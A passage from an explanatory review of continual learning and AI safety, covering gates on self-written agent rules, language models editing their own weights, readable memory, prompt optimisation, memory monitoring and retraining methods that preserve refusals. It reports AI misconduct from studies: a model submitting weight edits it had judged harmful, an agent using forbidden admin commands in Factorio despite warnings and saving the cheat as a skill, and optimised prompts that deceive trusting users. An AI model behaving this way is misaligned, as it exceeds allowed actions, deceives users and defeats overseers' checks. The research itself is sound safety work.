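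Tayebati and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline, which their data cannot separate. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too much text competing for the model's attention. The check on the whole set of rules was designed for this kind of problem, but it missed the decline because it covers only saved sessions, while the decline was spread over all the tasks. The check is also triggered by a drop of 0.05 in a single session, and this was a smaller loss across many sessions. Finally, a replay may not reproduce the clutter of a live session with dozens of rules to search through.

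A system can move a long way from the tested version in steps that each look harmless. For a gate meant to prevent drift, this is a more serious problem than a single bad rule. The Harness compares each new rule with the scores on record for a few sessions, not with the tested version's overall performance. A company could add a second gate that periodically runs the original and current versions on the same broad set of tasks, but this would repeat part of its release tests, and the costs of those tests make frequent retesting difficult.

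The gate also depends on its judges. During development, the judges marked agents down for using the harness's own tools to read notices and rules. They blamed those tools in about 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled, and gave 31 unjustified scores of zero. New instructions reduced the 14% to 0.17%. The researchers found this fault because they read the explanations. A less obvious bias could go unnoticed for months while affecting which rules survive.

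Tayebati and colleagues limit their claims to an agent that is not trying to defeat the gate, for instance by storing what it has learned elsewhere or by writing a rule whose harm the scores do not show. Their scores measure whether the agent does its job reliably, not what its values are, so a rule that made CodeBot more willing to help with malware could pass every test as long as the work got done. A developer could add safety scores so that the gate also rejected rules that lowered them, but this would cover only the kinds of harm that someone had thought to score. Whether any gate can keep its false acceptance rate low over a long series of updates is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about it.

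### Keeping changes on benchmark results

The Gödel machine, an older idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, sets a much higher standard of evidence. It is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected success. Nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs for a complex system.

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Their coding agent keeps an archive of its earlier versions, picks some as parents, has each parent modify its own code, and evaluates the offspring on coding benchmarks. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the archive lets the system explore many lines of development in parallel instead of committing to a single best version. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine,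 guides the search by measuring how productive a whole family of descendants is.

Like the Harness, the Darwin Gödel Machine has a part that the agent cannot change, the procedure that maintains the archive and chooses the parents. But Tayebati and colleagues point out that, unlike the Harness, it does not require a new version to preserve earlier successes. A benchmark total can rise even if the new version fails some tasks that the old one solved. They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine searches for improvements offline, whereas the Harness responds to failures during real work.

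That may be acceptable in a research archive, where nobody depends on any particular version and a poor one does no harm. It is a bigger problem in a deployed product. A programmer who relies on CodeBot for database work gains nothing from an update that makes it better on average if it gets better at web design but worse at databases.

Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let the system modify its own selection procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems that have since gone some way towards this, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Such systems may discover better ways to improve, but an outside gate requires that at least the part that decides what to keep stays out of the system's reach.

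### A model that edits its own weights

The Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine leave the model's weights unchanged. In November 2026, two research groups reported language models that edit weights directly, without training.

The first group, at the computer-science laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In 93% of its answers on the MATH-500 mathematics test, the small model repeated itself until it ran out of room. Astra examined the model's answers and weights, traced the repetition to two layers, and changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) that the small model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The method did not significantly improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated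 itself. Gemma's ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that an edit could remove.

In the second case, the model edited itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen3.5 family access to their own weights and asked them to get better at competition mathematics. At the start of a session, the model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It could write code to inspect and change its weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times, for example to answer the same problems with and without an edit. The software blocked every form of training, so the model had to work out each change for itself.

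In the first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. The results depended heavily on model size. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 comparisons, and its edited version solved nothing in any of them. It kept adding changes anyway and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its changes on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal any loss. It concluded that the changes had made things worse or had no effect, but still submitted them. Its score on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

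The largest model, with 27 billion weights, withdrew its edit in one session. In another, it submitted an edit that raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The withdrawn edit stayed in storage because the model put the code to remove it in its last message, and the software did not run code from that message. Fan and colleagues counted the edit as withdrawn because that was the model's stated decision. In a deployed system, the same failure would have left a rejected update in place.

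The 9-billion-weight model's failure is the clearest argument in either study for an outside gate. A handful of protected cases would have exposed the damage at once. Who made the decision would also have mattered, because the model submitted its edit even though it had judged the edit unfavourably, and another bad result might not have stopped it.

### An outside check that leaves the decision to the model

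Fan and colleagues added an outside check in the second version of the experiment, which they ran only on the 27-billion-weight model. They set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not see. Before the model submitted an edit, the software compared the edited weights with the original weights on 256 of those problems and reported the result. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

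In eight sessions, the model submitted an edit three times and withdrew five times. Three of the withdrawals came after it had found no edit worth keeping. The table leaves out those three sessions and shows the other five. Its last column gives the change in accuracy on 490 new problems. The model answered each problem eight times.

| Session | Edit | Result of the check, in points | Decision | Change on new problems, in points |
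|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | Removed a pattern linked to unfinished answers from layer 63, at five times its strength | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | Raised a decay setting in one layer | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not measured |
| 6 | Lowered a decay setting in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not measured |
| 8 | Raised the timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

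The model's decisions look sensible, since it submitted the edits that did well in the check and withdrew the two that made almost no difference. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 were far too large to be chance, but the gain in session 1 was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from fewer answers running out of room. The share of answers that ran out fell from 33.6% to 26.1% after the edit in session 8.

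The check only roughly predicted how large a gain would be. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both scored +2.5 on it, but on new problems one gained almost nothing and the other gained 6.6 points. Part of the reason may be that the check limited answers to a quarter of the length the final test allowed.

As Fan and colleagues write, the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the gains did not build on one another. No step compared a new edit with the version already in use. A strict gate can reject good updates as well as bad ones. If a gate had required each edit to beat its predecessor in the check, it would have rejected the session 8 edit, which scored +2.5 against its predecessor's +6.6 but turned out to be the best of all.

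The edits also did some damage. Before the main test, the researchers ran each submitted edit twice on 200 other new problems. After session 2's edit, only the original model solved two of the problems in both runs, and both losses held up in reruns with different random seeds. Session 1's edit had three such losses and session 8's had none. If one of session 2's two problems had been a protected case under a rule like the Harness's, the gate would probably have rejected an edit that raised overall accuracy by four points. Whether rejecting it would be right depends on what the system is for. An assistant for practising mathematics could accept the trade, but a hospital that relied on one of the lost abilities could not.

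The larger gains in the second version do not show that the outside check improved the edits, because Fan and colleagues changed several other things at the same time. The model could compare up to four edits side by side, had half an hour longer, and was told to test the parts of an edit separately and keep only what helped.

Another of their experiments shows why testing the parts of an edit is useful. They damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with random noise, until it could solve nothing. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, knowing only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix and correctly capped its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. The copy recovered to 33%, against 58.5% for the original. With the change to the damaged matrix alone, it would have reached 55%. The complete edit passed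 the model's own tests because the repaired copy did so much better than the broken one, and those tests didn't include a comparison with the simpler repair.

The evidence is very recent and comes from one family of models. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, noted in late November that the work had not been peer reviewed and that it had found no independent replication. All the self-edits were aimed at mathematics, and much of the gain came from fixing one fault, not finishing answers. As with the MIT group's result, it is unclear how much a model could gain when its errors have no single cause.

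Fan and colleagues argue that if models continue to modify themselves, people should evaluate each new version for safety as well as task performance, and confirm it before use. They also note that each edit is a short piece of code, which people can read, compare and undo. This makes such edits easier to inspect than ordinary retraining, which leaves no stated reason for the changes to the weights. But a reviewer who reads that a timing setting has gone up by 0.5 in 48 layers still knows very little about how the model's behaviour will change. The reviewer has to rely on tests for that, and the tests in this study measured only whether answers were correct and whether they finished, not whether the edited model would still refuse a harmful request.

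## The case for learning only in records people can read and undo

A reviewer can read a written rule such as "restart the payment service after every configuration change" and know what the system will now do differently, which they can't learn from a list of changed weights. Some researchers therefore want deployed systems to leave their weights alone and store what they learn as plain text, which people can inspect, edit and delete. This is looser than a strict freeze, because the persistent state can change every day. It can be combined with a gate, and it gives people a description of each lesson, which the gate's scores don't provide.

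Aether argues for this approach throughout its series on continual learning. It would like future agents to resemble Claude Code, which must make a visible tool call to save a note and lets users edit its notes. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses the term "legible learning" for methods that store the results of training in a form people can read.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey and framework for agent memory, explains that a lesson stored in a model's weights takes a lot of resources to write and is hard to date, trace or delete. But the model applies it without looking anything up, and may apply it to cases unlike the one it was learned from. A lesson stored as text is easy to add and remove, but the agent has to find and reread it each time.

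Aether acknowledges that model weights will store some knowledge more efficiently, but recommends that designers keep as much as they can in text. It argues that an early lead for text could last. Developers who have built tools around readable notes, and who use the notes to find bugs, would lose the use of both if they switched to a method that learns in the weights, so they would switch only if that method were clearly better.

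### Four ways a memory can be readable or opaque

Aether's researchers separate four properties of a memory system.

| Property | Readable end | Opaque end |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | CodeBot saves the sentence "this project uses pnpm" | CodeBot saves a string of numbers that only its own model can process |
| Retrieval | CodeBot opens a named file, and the log shows which one | CodeBot picks the entries whose numerical codes lie closest to the current task, and nobody can say why one ranked first |
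| Modularity | The notes sit in a folder, and removing it restores the tested system | The lessons are mixed into the model and cannot be detached |
| Use | CodeBot mentions the note in its written reasoning before acting on it | The note alters CodeBot's output without appearing in its reasoning |

A system can do well on one property and badly on another. An assistant may store plain sentences but find them with an opaque numerical search. A small set of extra weights trained for one customer is modular, since the developer can detach it, but nobody can read it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that saving a model's internal activations to disk makes them last longer without making them readable.

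Use is probably the hardest of the four to guarantee. An engineer can choose the file format and the search method, but whether the model's reasoning mentions a note depends on the model.

### Turning rewards into written instructions

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model's weights towards outputs that earn a high reward. Prompt optimisation uses the same rewards to improve the model's written instructions instead. Biddulph and Carroll used a method called GEPA, which works in a loop:

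1. A model called the executor attempts many training tasks under an initial system prompt.
2. A reward function scores its answers.
3. A second language model, the optimiser, reads the tasks, answers and scores, and writes a new prompt meant to earn more.
4. The executor tries again with the new prompt. The procedure keeps the prompts that score best and repeats.

The update formula changes s and keeps θ fixed. The optimiser can influence the executor only through the prompt, so it must put whatever it learns about earning reward into words.

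To test whether a bad lesson would be visible in a record people can read, Biddulph and Carroll built three settings with deliberately faulty rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, simulated users described mistaken or speculative ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. In the third, the model had to build chains of linked words and criticise its own work. A language model graded the result after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

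In the second setting, the optimiser wrote out the whole scheme in a prompt. The prompt told the executor to search its memory for how the user handles advice. It labelled users who consult doctors or check facts "skeptics" and told the executor to debunk their suspicions. It labelled users who follow advice without review "believers" and told the executor to confirm their suspicions with talk of security reports and quantum technology. By contrast, models trained with RL on the same reward very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they were sorting users by trust.

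Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the rest, such as advice on citing psychology and recommending professional help. After this step, which has no counterpart in RL, the faulty reward generally fell, exploitation became less frequent, and performance on what the researchers actually wanted rose.

In all three settings, prompts that led to frequent exploitation of the reward usually described the exploit. They did so more consistently than the reasoning of RL-trained models that exploited the reward about as often. But the researchers chose settings where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first. They note that cheating in coding takes planning and usually does show in the model's reasoning, so prompts may have less of an advantage there.

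The method also performed worse than RL in two of the three settings, where no optimised prompt earned as much reward. Showing the optimiser examples from an RL-trained model closed part of the gap. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the method, however, claims in its subtitle that prompt evolution can outperform RL. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words, and doubt that one prompt could hold everything useful. Aether suggests using prompt optimisation for the updates that matter most for safety and RL for the rest, but nobody has yet shown how to identify those updates in advance.

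Even a developer who plans to train the weights could run prompt optimisation first to find faults in the reward. Cursor discovered from its monitoring that Composer had learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. A prompt optimiser using the same reward might have written that strategy into a prompt before any user encountered it.

### Versioned records in Prime Agent

Prompt optimisation produces one document per training run, but an agent that learns as it works produces many small records that someone has to keep track of. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness that sorts these records by type. Prompt notes hold instructions about behaviour, memories hold facts, skills hold procedures the agent can run, and subagent specifications hold roles it can assign to copies of itself. A record belongs to one session unless the agent or user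 explicitly makes it global.

The agent can request a change to a record directly, or the /refine command can start a background model that reads the recent history and proposes changes. The harness applies each change between turns and stores what triggered it and what it was meant to achieve. It also keeps earlier versions, so a user can trace a record to its origin and roll it back. The agent can add to the base prompt but cannot rewrite it.

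If CodeBot worked this way, "save a note only after the same correction has come up twice" would be a prompt note, and "the tests need Redis" would be a memory. A reviewer worried about changes to CodeBot's objective could read the prompt notes first. The sorting is imperfect, because some facts also work as instructions.

One of the tests shows how little versioning does on its own. Karten and colleagues had an agent play Factorio, a game about building factories. The agent discovered that administrator commands could place resources straight into its machines, and used them despite periodic messages from the harness against cheating. It then saved the trick as a reusable skill. The skill was readable, versioned and easy to roll back, but the system had no step that would reject it. Its stated purpose might even have looked reasonable, since the trick did speed up production. Karten and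 colleagues conclude that safe deployment also requires restricting what the agent can do and checking its state independently.

### Monitoring what a system remembers

A person or a second model could do some of that checking by reading each new memory as the agent saves it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends this particularly for changes to the agent's goals. Without memory, an agent loses its conclusions about its own purposes when a session ends, but with memory it can keep them. If it has to store them in words, a monitor may notice a worrying conclusion before the agent acts on it.

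Monitoring an AI system's memory can catch problems that are hard to see in any single conversation. Suppose hundreds of users complain about CodeBot's security warnings, and CodeBot saves the note "leave out warnings about insecure code unless asked". No single complaint would alarm anyone, but the note records in one line what CodeBot learned from all of them. A monitor can flag that line, and a person can delete it.

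This only works if written memories reflect what drives the system's behaviour, and Biddulph and Carroll found two ways in which they may not. First, a tendency already in the weights may not appear in any text. In an early version of the word-chain task, the executor often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the optimiser did not need to add an instruction to skip it. Second, wording can have effects that its meaning does not suggest. In a few cases, the cleaning model removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it, so exploitation fell but did not stop. One prompt still described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the executor continued to copy answers from a fake grading script more often. Another still included an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which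 tended to bring back the pseudoscience.

In a more extreme example, *GEPA* reversed the reward so that the optimiser looked for prompts that made a model worse at mathematics. The prompts could include extra material such as trivia, but they could not contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. Someone checking that prompt for false or forbidden instructions would have found little to object to.

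Text makes it easy to test what a note does, whatever it appears to mean. A developer can delete the note, replay some tasks and compare the results, much as the Self-Healing Harness tests a new rule. Nobody can run the same test on a single lesson stored in a model's weights. As with the Harness, the test covers only the behaviour the developer thinks to score.

### Byrnes's objection

The approach may also be unable to support the most ambitious kind of learning, which builds whole new ways of thinking, each resting on the last. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that this kind of learning requires changes to the weights. His examples are AlphaZero, a program that went from random moves to expert play in board games by playing against itself many times, and a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35. Byrnes says no system of scratchpads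 could replace those twenty years of learning.

Byrnes imagines a developer who trains a language model on data from which all linear algebra has been removed. The developer then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and asks it to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

Byrnes bases this on how these models produce text. For each new token, the input passes once through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. To use eigenvectors, a model first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A normal model has these ideas in its weights. The model in the experiment would have to work through the whole chain in a single pass, then start again for the next token because its weights would not have changed. He thinks taking notes would not help, because the notes would just be more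 text to read, like the textbooks. A human student can learn from the same books because her brain changes as she reads.

A commenter on the post replies that notes do more than this. When a model writes down a conclusion, the output of its last layer becomes input to its first, so a long calculation can continue over many passes. A model could slowly work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and absorb it quickly from then on. RL could train it to write such explanations well. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations. The two disagree about whether any text could enable a model that has never encountered linear algebra to use eigenvectors within one pass. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has done the experiment.

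Another reply is that most jobs do not require open-ended learning. Aether makes this point about an agent that could take over an ordinary office job, and the commenter on Byrnes's post extends it to AI research, where models already know the relevant statistics and computer science. Byrnes partly agrees about ordinary work. He says a person who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new, by recombining what they already knew. CodeBot likewise understood package managers before release and only has to remember which one the company uses.

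If Byrnes is right, readable records suit assistants better than systems meant to found new sciences, and developers of those systems would have the strongest reason to let the weights change. Text-based learning would also be somewhat safer, because a system that can only recombine what its weights already contain has less room to move away from the tested version. It could still learn to cheat, as the Factorio agent did without needing any new concepts.

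### What persistent state gained on benchmarks

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what current agents gain from keeping their records. Five agents worked through short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each problem by default. Their weights never changed. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation history, code and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started each problem from nothing.

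The main measure rewards finding good solutions early. If B is the time allowed and r(t) is the score of the best solution found by time t, it is the average of r over the whole period:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

Suppose an agent starting without records submits a solution that scores 0.8 after 15 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it. Its U is 0.8 × 15/30, or 0.40. If an agent with records submits an equally good solution after 6 minutes, its U is 0.8 × 24/30, or 0.64. The second agent's U is 0.24 higher, although its final answer is no better.

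The results below are in points out of 100. Each gain is how much higher an agent scored when it kept its records than when it started fresh.

| Agent's model | Final score when starting fresh | Gain in U | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

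All five agents worked faster with their records, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. On average, agents with records led in the best score so far by 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed and by 1.2 points at the end. Most of the benefit came from the first usable solution, which agents with records reached sooner and often made better. When Qin and colleagues set aside the wait for that first solution and its quality, no agent kept an advantage. The two agents that were strongest from a fresh start showed no gain at the end, perhaps because they had less to learn from earlier problems.

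A kept session contains much more than lessons, so Qin and colleagues also tested written lessons separately, on the energy forecasting problems. Each agent started every problem fresh but received "insight cards" it had written about earlier problems, which included the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which it might fail. For comparison, the researchers also gave agents cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four models tested, but those three were then slower to find good solutions overall. Compared with no cards, unrelated cards raised the final scores of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant cards did, so it would be a mistake to credit those agents' improvement to the lessons on the cards.

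Some lessons did harm. Very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model, and other agents applied old lessons where they no longer fit. The study covers only three to five problems per series, and apart from repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, each comparison uses a single pair of runs.

Other benchmark gains are weaker evidence about memory than they first appear. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but the agents carried their memory forward with or without the feedback, so the gain does not measure the effect of memory. Karten and colleagues report that Prime Agent raised a score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, from 30% to 95.5%. They took the lower figure from a published result rather than a matched run of their own, and Prime Agent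 also adds a persistent programming environment and subagents. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of the harness's memory.

### Unread, outdated and copied files

Biddulph and Carroll think a person could carefully inspect the result of prompt optimisation, because each run ends in a single prompt. An agent that writes notes all day produces far more to read. In the Self-Healing Harness experiments, agents proposed about 144 rules per run. At two minutes a rule, a reviewer would need nearly five hours per run. A company that doesn't have time for this will probably give the reading to another model, but a model doing that job missed the leftover phrases in Biddulph and Carroll's prompts. Readable notes that no person reads still help an investigator after something goes wrong, but they do not prevent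 the first failure.

Old notes also pile up. If CodeBot's company replaces pnpm with another program, the note about pnpm causes errors until someone removes it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that as a store grows, outdated and conflicting entries make the right one harder to find, and a useful entry can rank so low in search results that the agent effectively forgets it. Expiry dates like Copilot's clear out unused notes, but an outdated note that the agent consults every day would never expire. Qin and colleagues suggest recording where each lesson came from and when it applies, and revising it when new evidence contradicts it.

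Text is also easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, another agent can take on its habits, and possibly its goals, by loading those files, whereas copying lessons held in the weights requires access to the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that text may be more dangerous in this respect. It still treats shared memories that nobody can read as the greater concern, because people can at least search text files for a harmful instruction and delete the copies they find.

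## The case for open learning with values trained to last

Some people would let a deployed system keep changing its weights and focus on giving it values that survive the changes. If Byrnes is right that notes cannot replace years of learning, a system confined to readable records will never become a real expert. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the opening post of Aether's series, observes that current agents seem poor at drawing a general lesson from a few experiences and using it repeatedly. An agent that can't do this is less useful and takes longer to correct when it goes wrong.

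The argument also rests on a prediction about the market. If customers want systems that learn, companies will sell them, and a rule against learning will mainly restrain the most careful developers. It would then be better to work on making safe behaviour last through retraining than to rely on such a rule.

### The market for retraining from use

The start-up Trajectory sells a platform that retrains companies' AI models on feedback from their use. A customer connects an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to its own software and collects feedback on the results for the platform to use. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) gives the example of Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. Trajectory improves the model using conversations in which an assistant failed and passed the customer to a human operator. A frozen model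 would repeat those failures until its next release.

Trajectory launched in May 2026 with $15 million. It later raised another $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, when it had 18 employees, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Nvidia is both an investor and a customer. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models to analyse contracts and value companies. Inc. Russia reports that the developers compare today's models to very bright graduate students in their first job, but say the economy values people with thirty years' experience more.

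These sums show that investors expect demand, but not that the retrained models work better, which is Trajectory's own claim. Infobae also notes that success is easy to measure in programming but not in many other fields. If Decagon measured success by the number of conversations passed to a human, an assistant could improve its score by solving more problems or by making the human harder to reach.

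Open weights make the commercial pressure hard to contain. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a retrained version of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models frozen, other companies could still build learning systems by retraining open-weight models. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that developers will release open-source agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread.

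Michael Elabd, one of Trajectory's founders, says that human involvement makes its approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement. People decide what counts as good work, but Inc. Russia describes the retraining as automatic. A lawyer who sets the standard for a good contract analysis is not checking whether the retrained model still refuses harmful requests, so the retraining procedure would have to preserve those refusals.

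### Protecting refusals as an old skill

Retraining can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting. If this is right, methods for protecting old skills should also protect refusals.

They tested six such methods in a setting like Trajectory's, where a provider retrains a model on a customer's data. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta, for safety on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Then they retrained it on 5,000 school math problems and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answers unsafely.

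| Method | How it protects the old behaviour | Attack success rate | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | It does not | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Merges the safety-trained and retrained weights afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
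| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Dark Experience Replay | Replays stored harmful requests and matches the safe model's response | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 22.0% |

Alssum and colleagues judged Dark Experience Replay the best overall. The provider stores some harmful requests, x, together with z, the scores that the safe model gave each possible next token when it refused them. Retraining then minimises this quantity:

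L = L_task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_task is the model's error on the customer's data, f(x) is the set of scores the model currently gives for a stored request, and λ sets how much weight the provider puts on the old behaviour. The second term is zero when the model responds to the stored requests exactly as before, and grows as its responses diverge from the old ones. The stored requests are much like protected cases, except that the model trains on them during the update rather than being tested on them afterwards.

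EWC restrains the weights themselves:

L = L_task + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i in the safe model, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered for safe behaviour. The penalty lets unimportant weights move freely and holds important ones in place. On the mathematics data, the model with this penalty still answered almost half of the harmful requests.

The differences between methods widened when the researchers made a tenth of the customer's data harmful. The attack success rate was then 76.7% with ordinary retraining, 16.6% with A-GEM, 2.7% with Learning without Forgetting and 2.3% with Dark Experience Replay. With a fifth of the data harmful, the rate rose to 55.6% for Learning without Forgetting but only to 3.5% for Dark Experience Replay. Dark Experience Replay also required the provider to store few examples. With a tenth of the data harmful, the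 attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 stored requests and 3.5% with 50.

After retraining on the partly harmful mathematics data, the model protected by Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary retraining. Its low attack success rate may therefore be partly due to refusing more requests in general. The experiments also cover only one round of retraining, whereas a system that learns from use would go through many.

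### Choosing which examples to learn from

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, retrained models on four tasks in a row: following general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Their method looks for training examples that are harmless in content but do the most damage to the model's safety, and leaves them out. It needs no stored safety examples.

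Each training example has a gradient, which is the change to the weights computed from that example. The gradient is large when the model's answer is far from the target answer, the one it is being trained to give. Many of the examples with large gradients have very short target answers, such as a category label, but the model's safety training taught it to write at length. Training on these examples moved the models' outputs back towards those of the original model, before any safety training.

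For each batch, the method sets aside examples with unusually high or low error and calculates the gradients of the rest. It then trains on those whose gradients are closest in size to the median, keeping enough to make up a fifth of the original batch. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages and three runs. The starting figures come from a separate experiment with the same models.

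| Model | Before retraining | Ordinary retraining | Randomly chosen examples | Examples chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not given | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The comparison with random selection matters because training on fewer examples would do less damage however they were chosen. Choosing examples by gradient did much better than choosing them at random, and it did not make the models noticeably worse at their tasks. On Qwen3-4B, it also prevented most of a 32.5-point drop in mathematics that followed the medical training. The method increases computation by 51%.

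Selection slowed the loss of safe behaviour but did not stop it. Qwen2.5-7B still became about five times as likely to answer a harmful request as at the start, and LLaMA-3.1-8B nearly six times. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

A gradual loss could also end abruptly. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work that describes a "safety basin", a region around the safety-trained weights where the model's refusals hold. Refusals fail sharply once the weights leave this region. A bounded update that stayed inside the basin would be fairly safe. But finding the edge requires changing the weights in many directions and testing the model each time, which takes too much computation to do throughout training.

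### Repeating character training

Character training aims to give a model broader traits than a tendency to refuse certain requests. The developer describes these traits in a document called a constitution. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training* outlines a two-stage procedure. First, the developer trains the model to answer as a stronger model does with the constitution in its context. Then the model answers introspective questions about the constitution, two copies of it discuss the document for ten turns, and the developer trains the model on the transcripts.

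*Open Character Training* (2025) tested how firmly models held 11 personas when instructed to break character. Models that had a persona only in their system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Models trained with both stages of the method held their personas better than those trained only to imitate a teacher model. This is encouraging, but further training is a harder test than hostile instructions because it changes the weights that store the character.

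Chan points out that many alignment techniques assume a single static model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating character training as the model changes. For example, CodeBot's developer would retrain it each day on programmers' feedback, then give it a small amount of character training before redeploying it. Character training would again come last, partly restoring the advantage that safety measures lose when a system learns after release.

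Aether presents this as something laboratories might require and reports no trial of it. If a day's work undid slightly more than the character training restored, the loss would still accumulate. A system that updated its weights during a conversation could also change before the next training session. Outside researchers have little published work to draw on, because character training was still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026, according to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026).

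Open weights are a further problem for all these methods, because a company that retrains a downloaded model can leave them out. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses hope for advances that would make a model's character much harder to override, even by retraining the weights directly. The argument from commercial pressure depends on that durability, because without it the companies least willing to hold back would also be the ones least likely to protect the model's values.

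### When the task changes

When a learning system's tasks change, it may break a rule that has stayed the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated the sequence. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and in every task the arm was penalized for tipping it.

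Constrained policy optimisation, an established method for learning under safety limits, succeeded at 85% of the tasks. But violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the mug was no less important. They rose again the second time the arm switched to the button.

The researchers' own method, Safe EWC, avoided these spikes. It adds the EWC penalty to protect earlier learning and subtracts the safety cost, C, from the reward, r:

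r_safe = r − 5C

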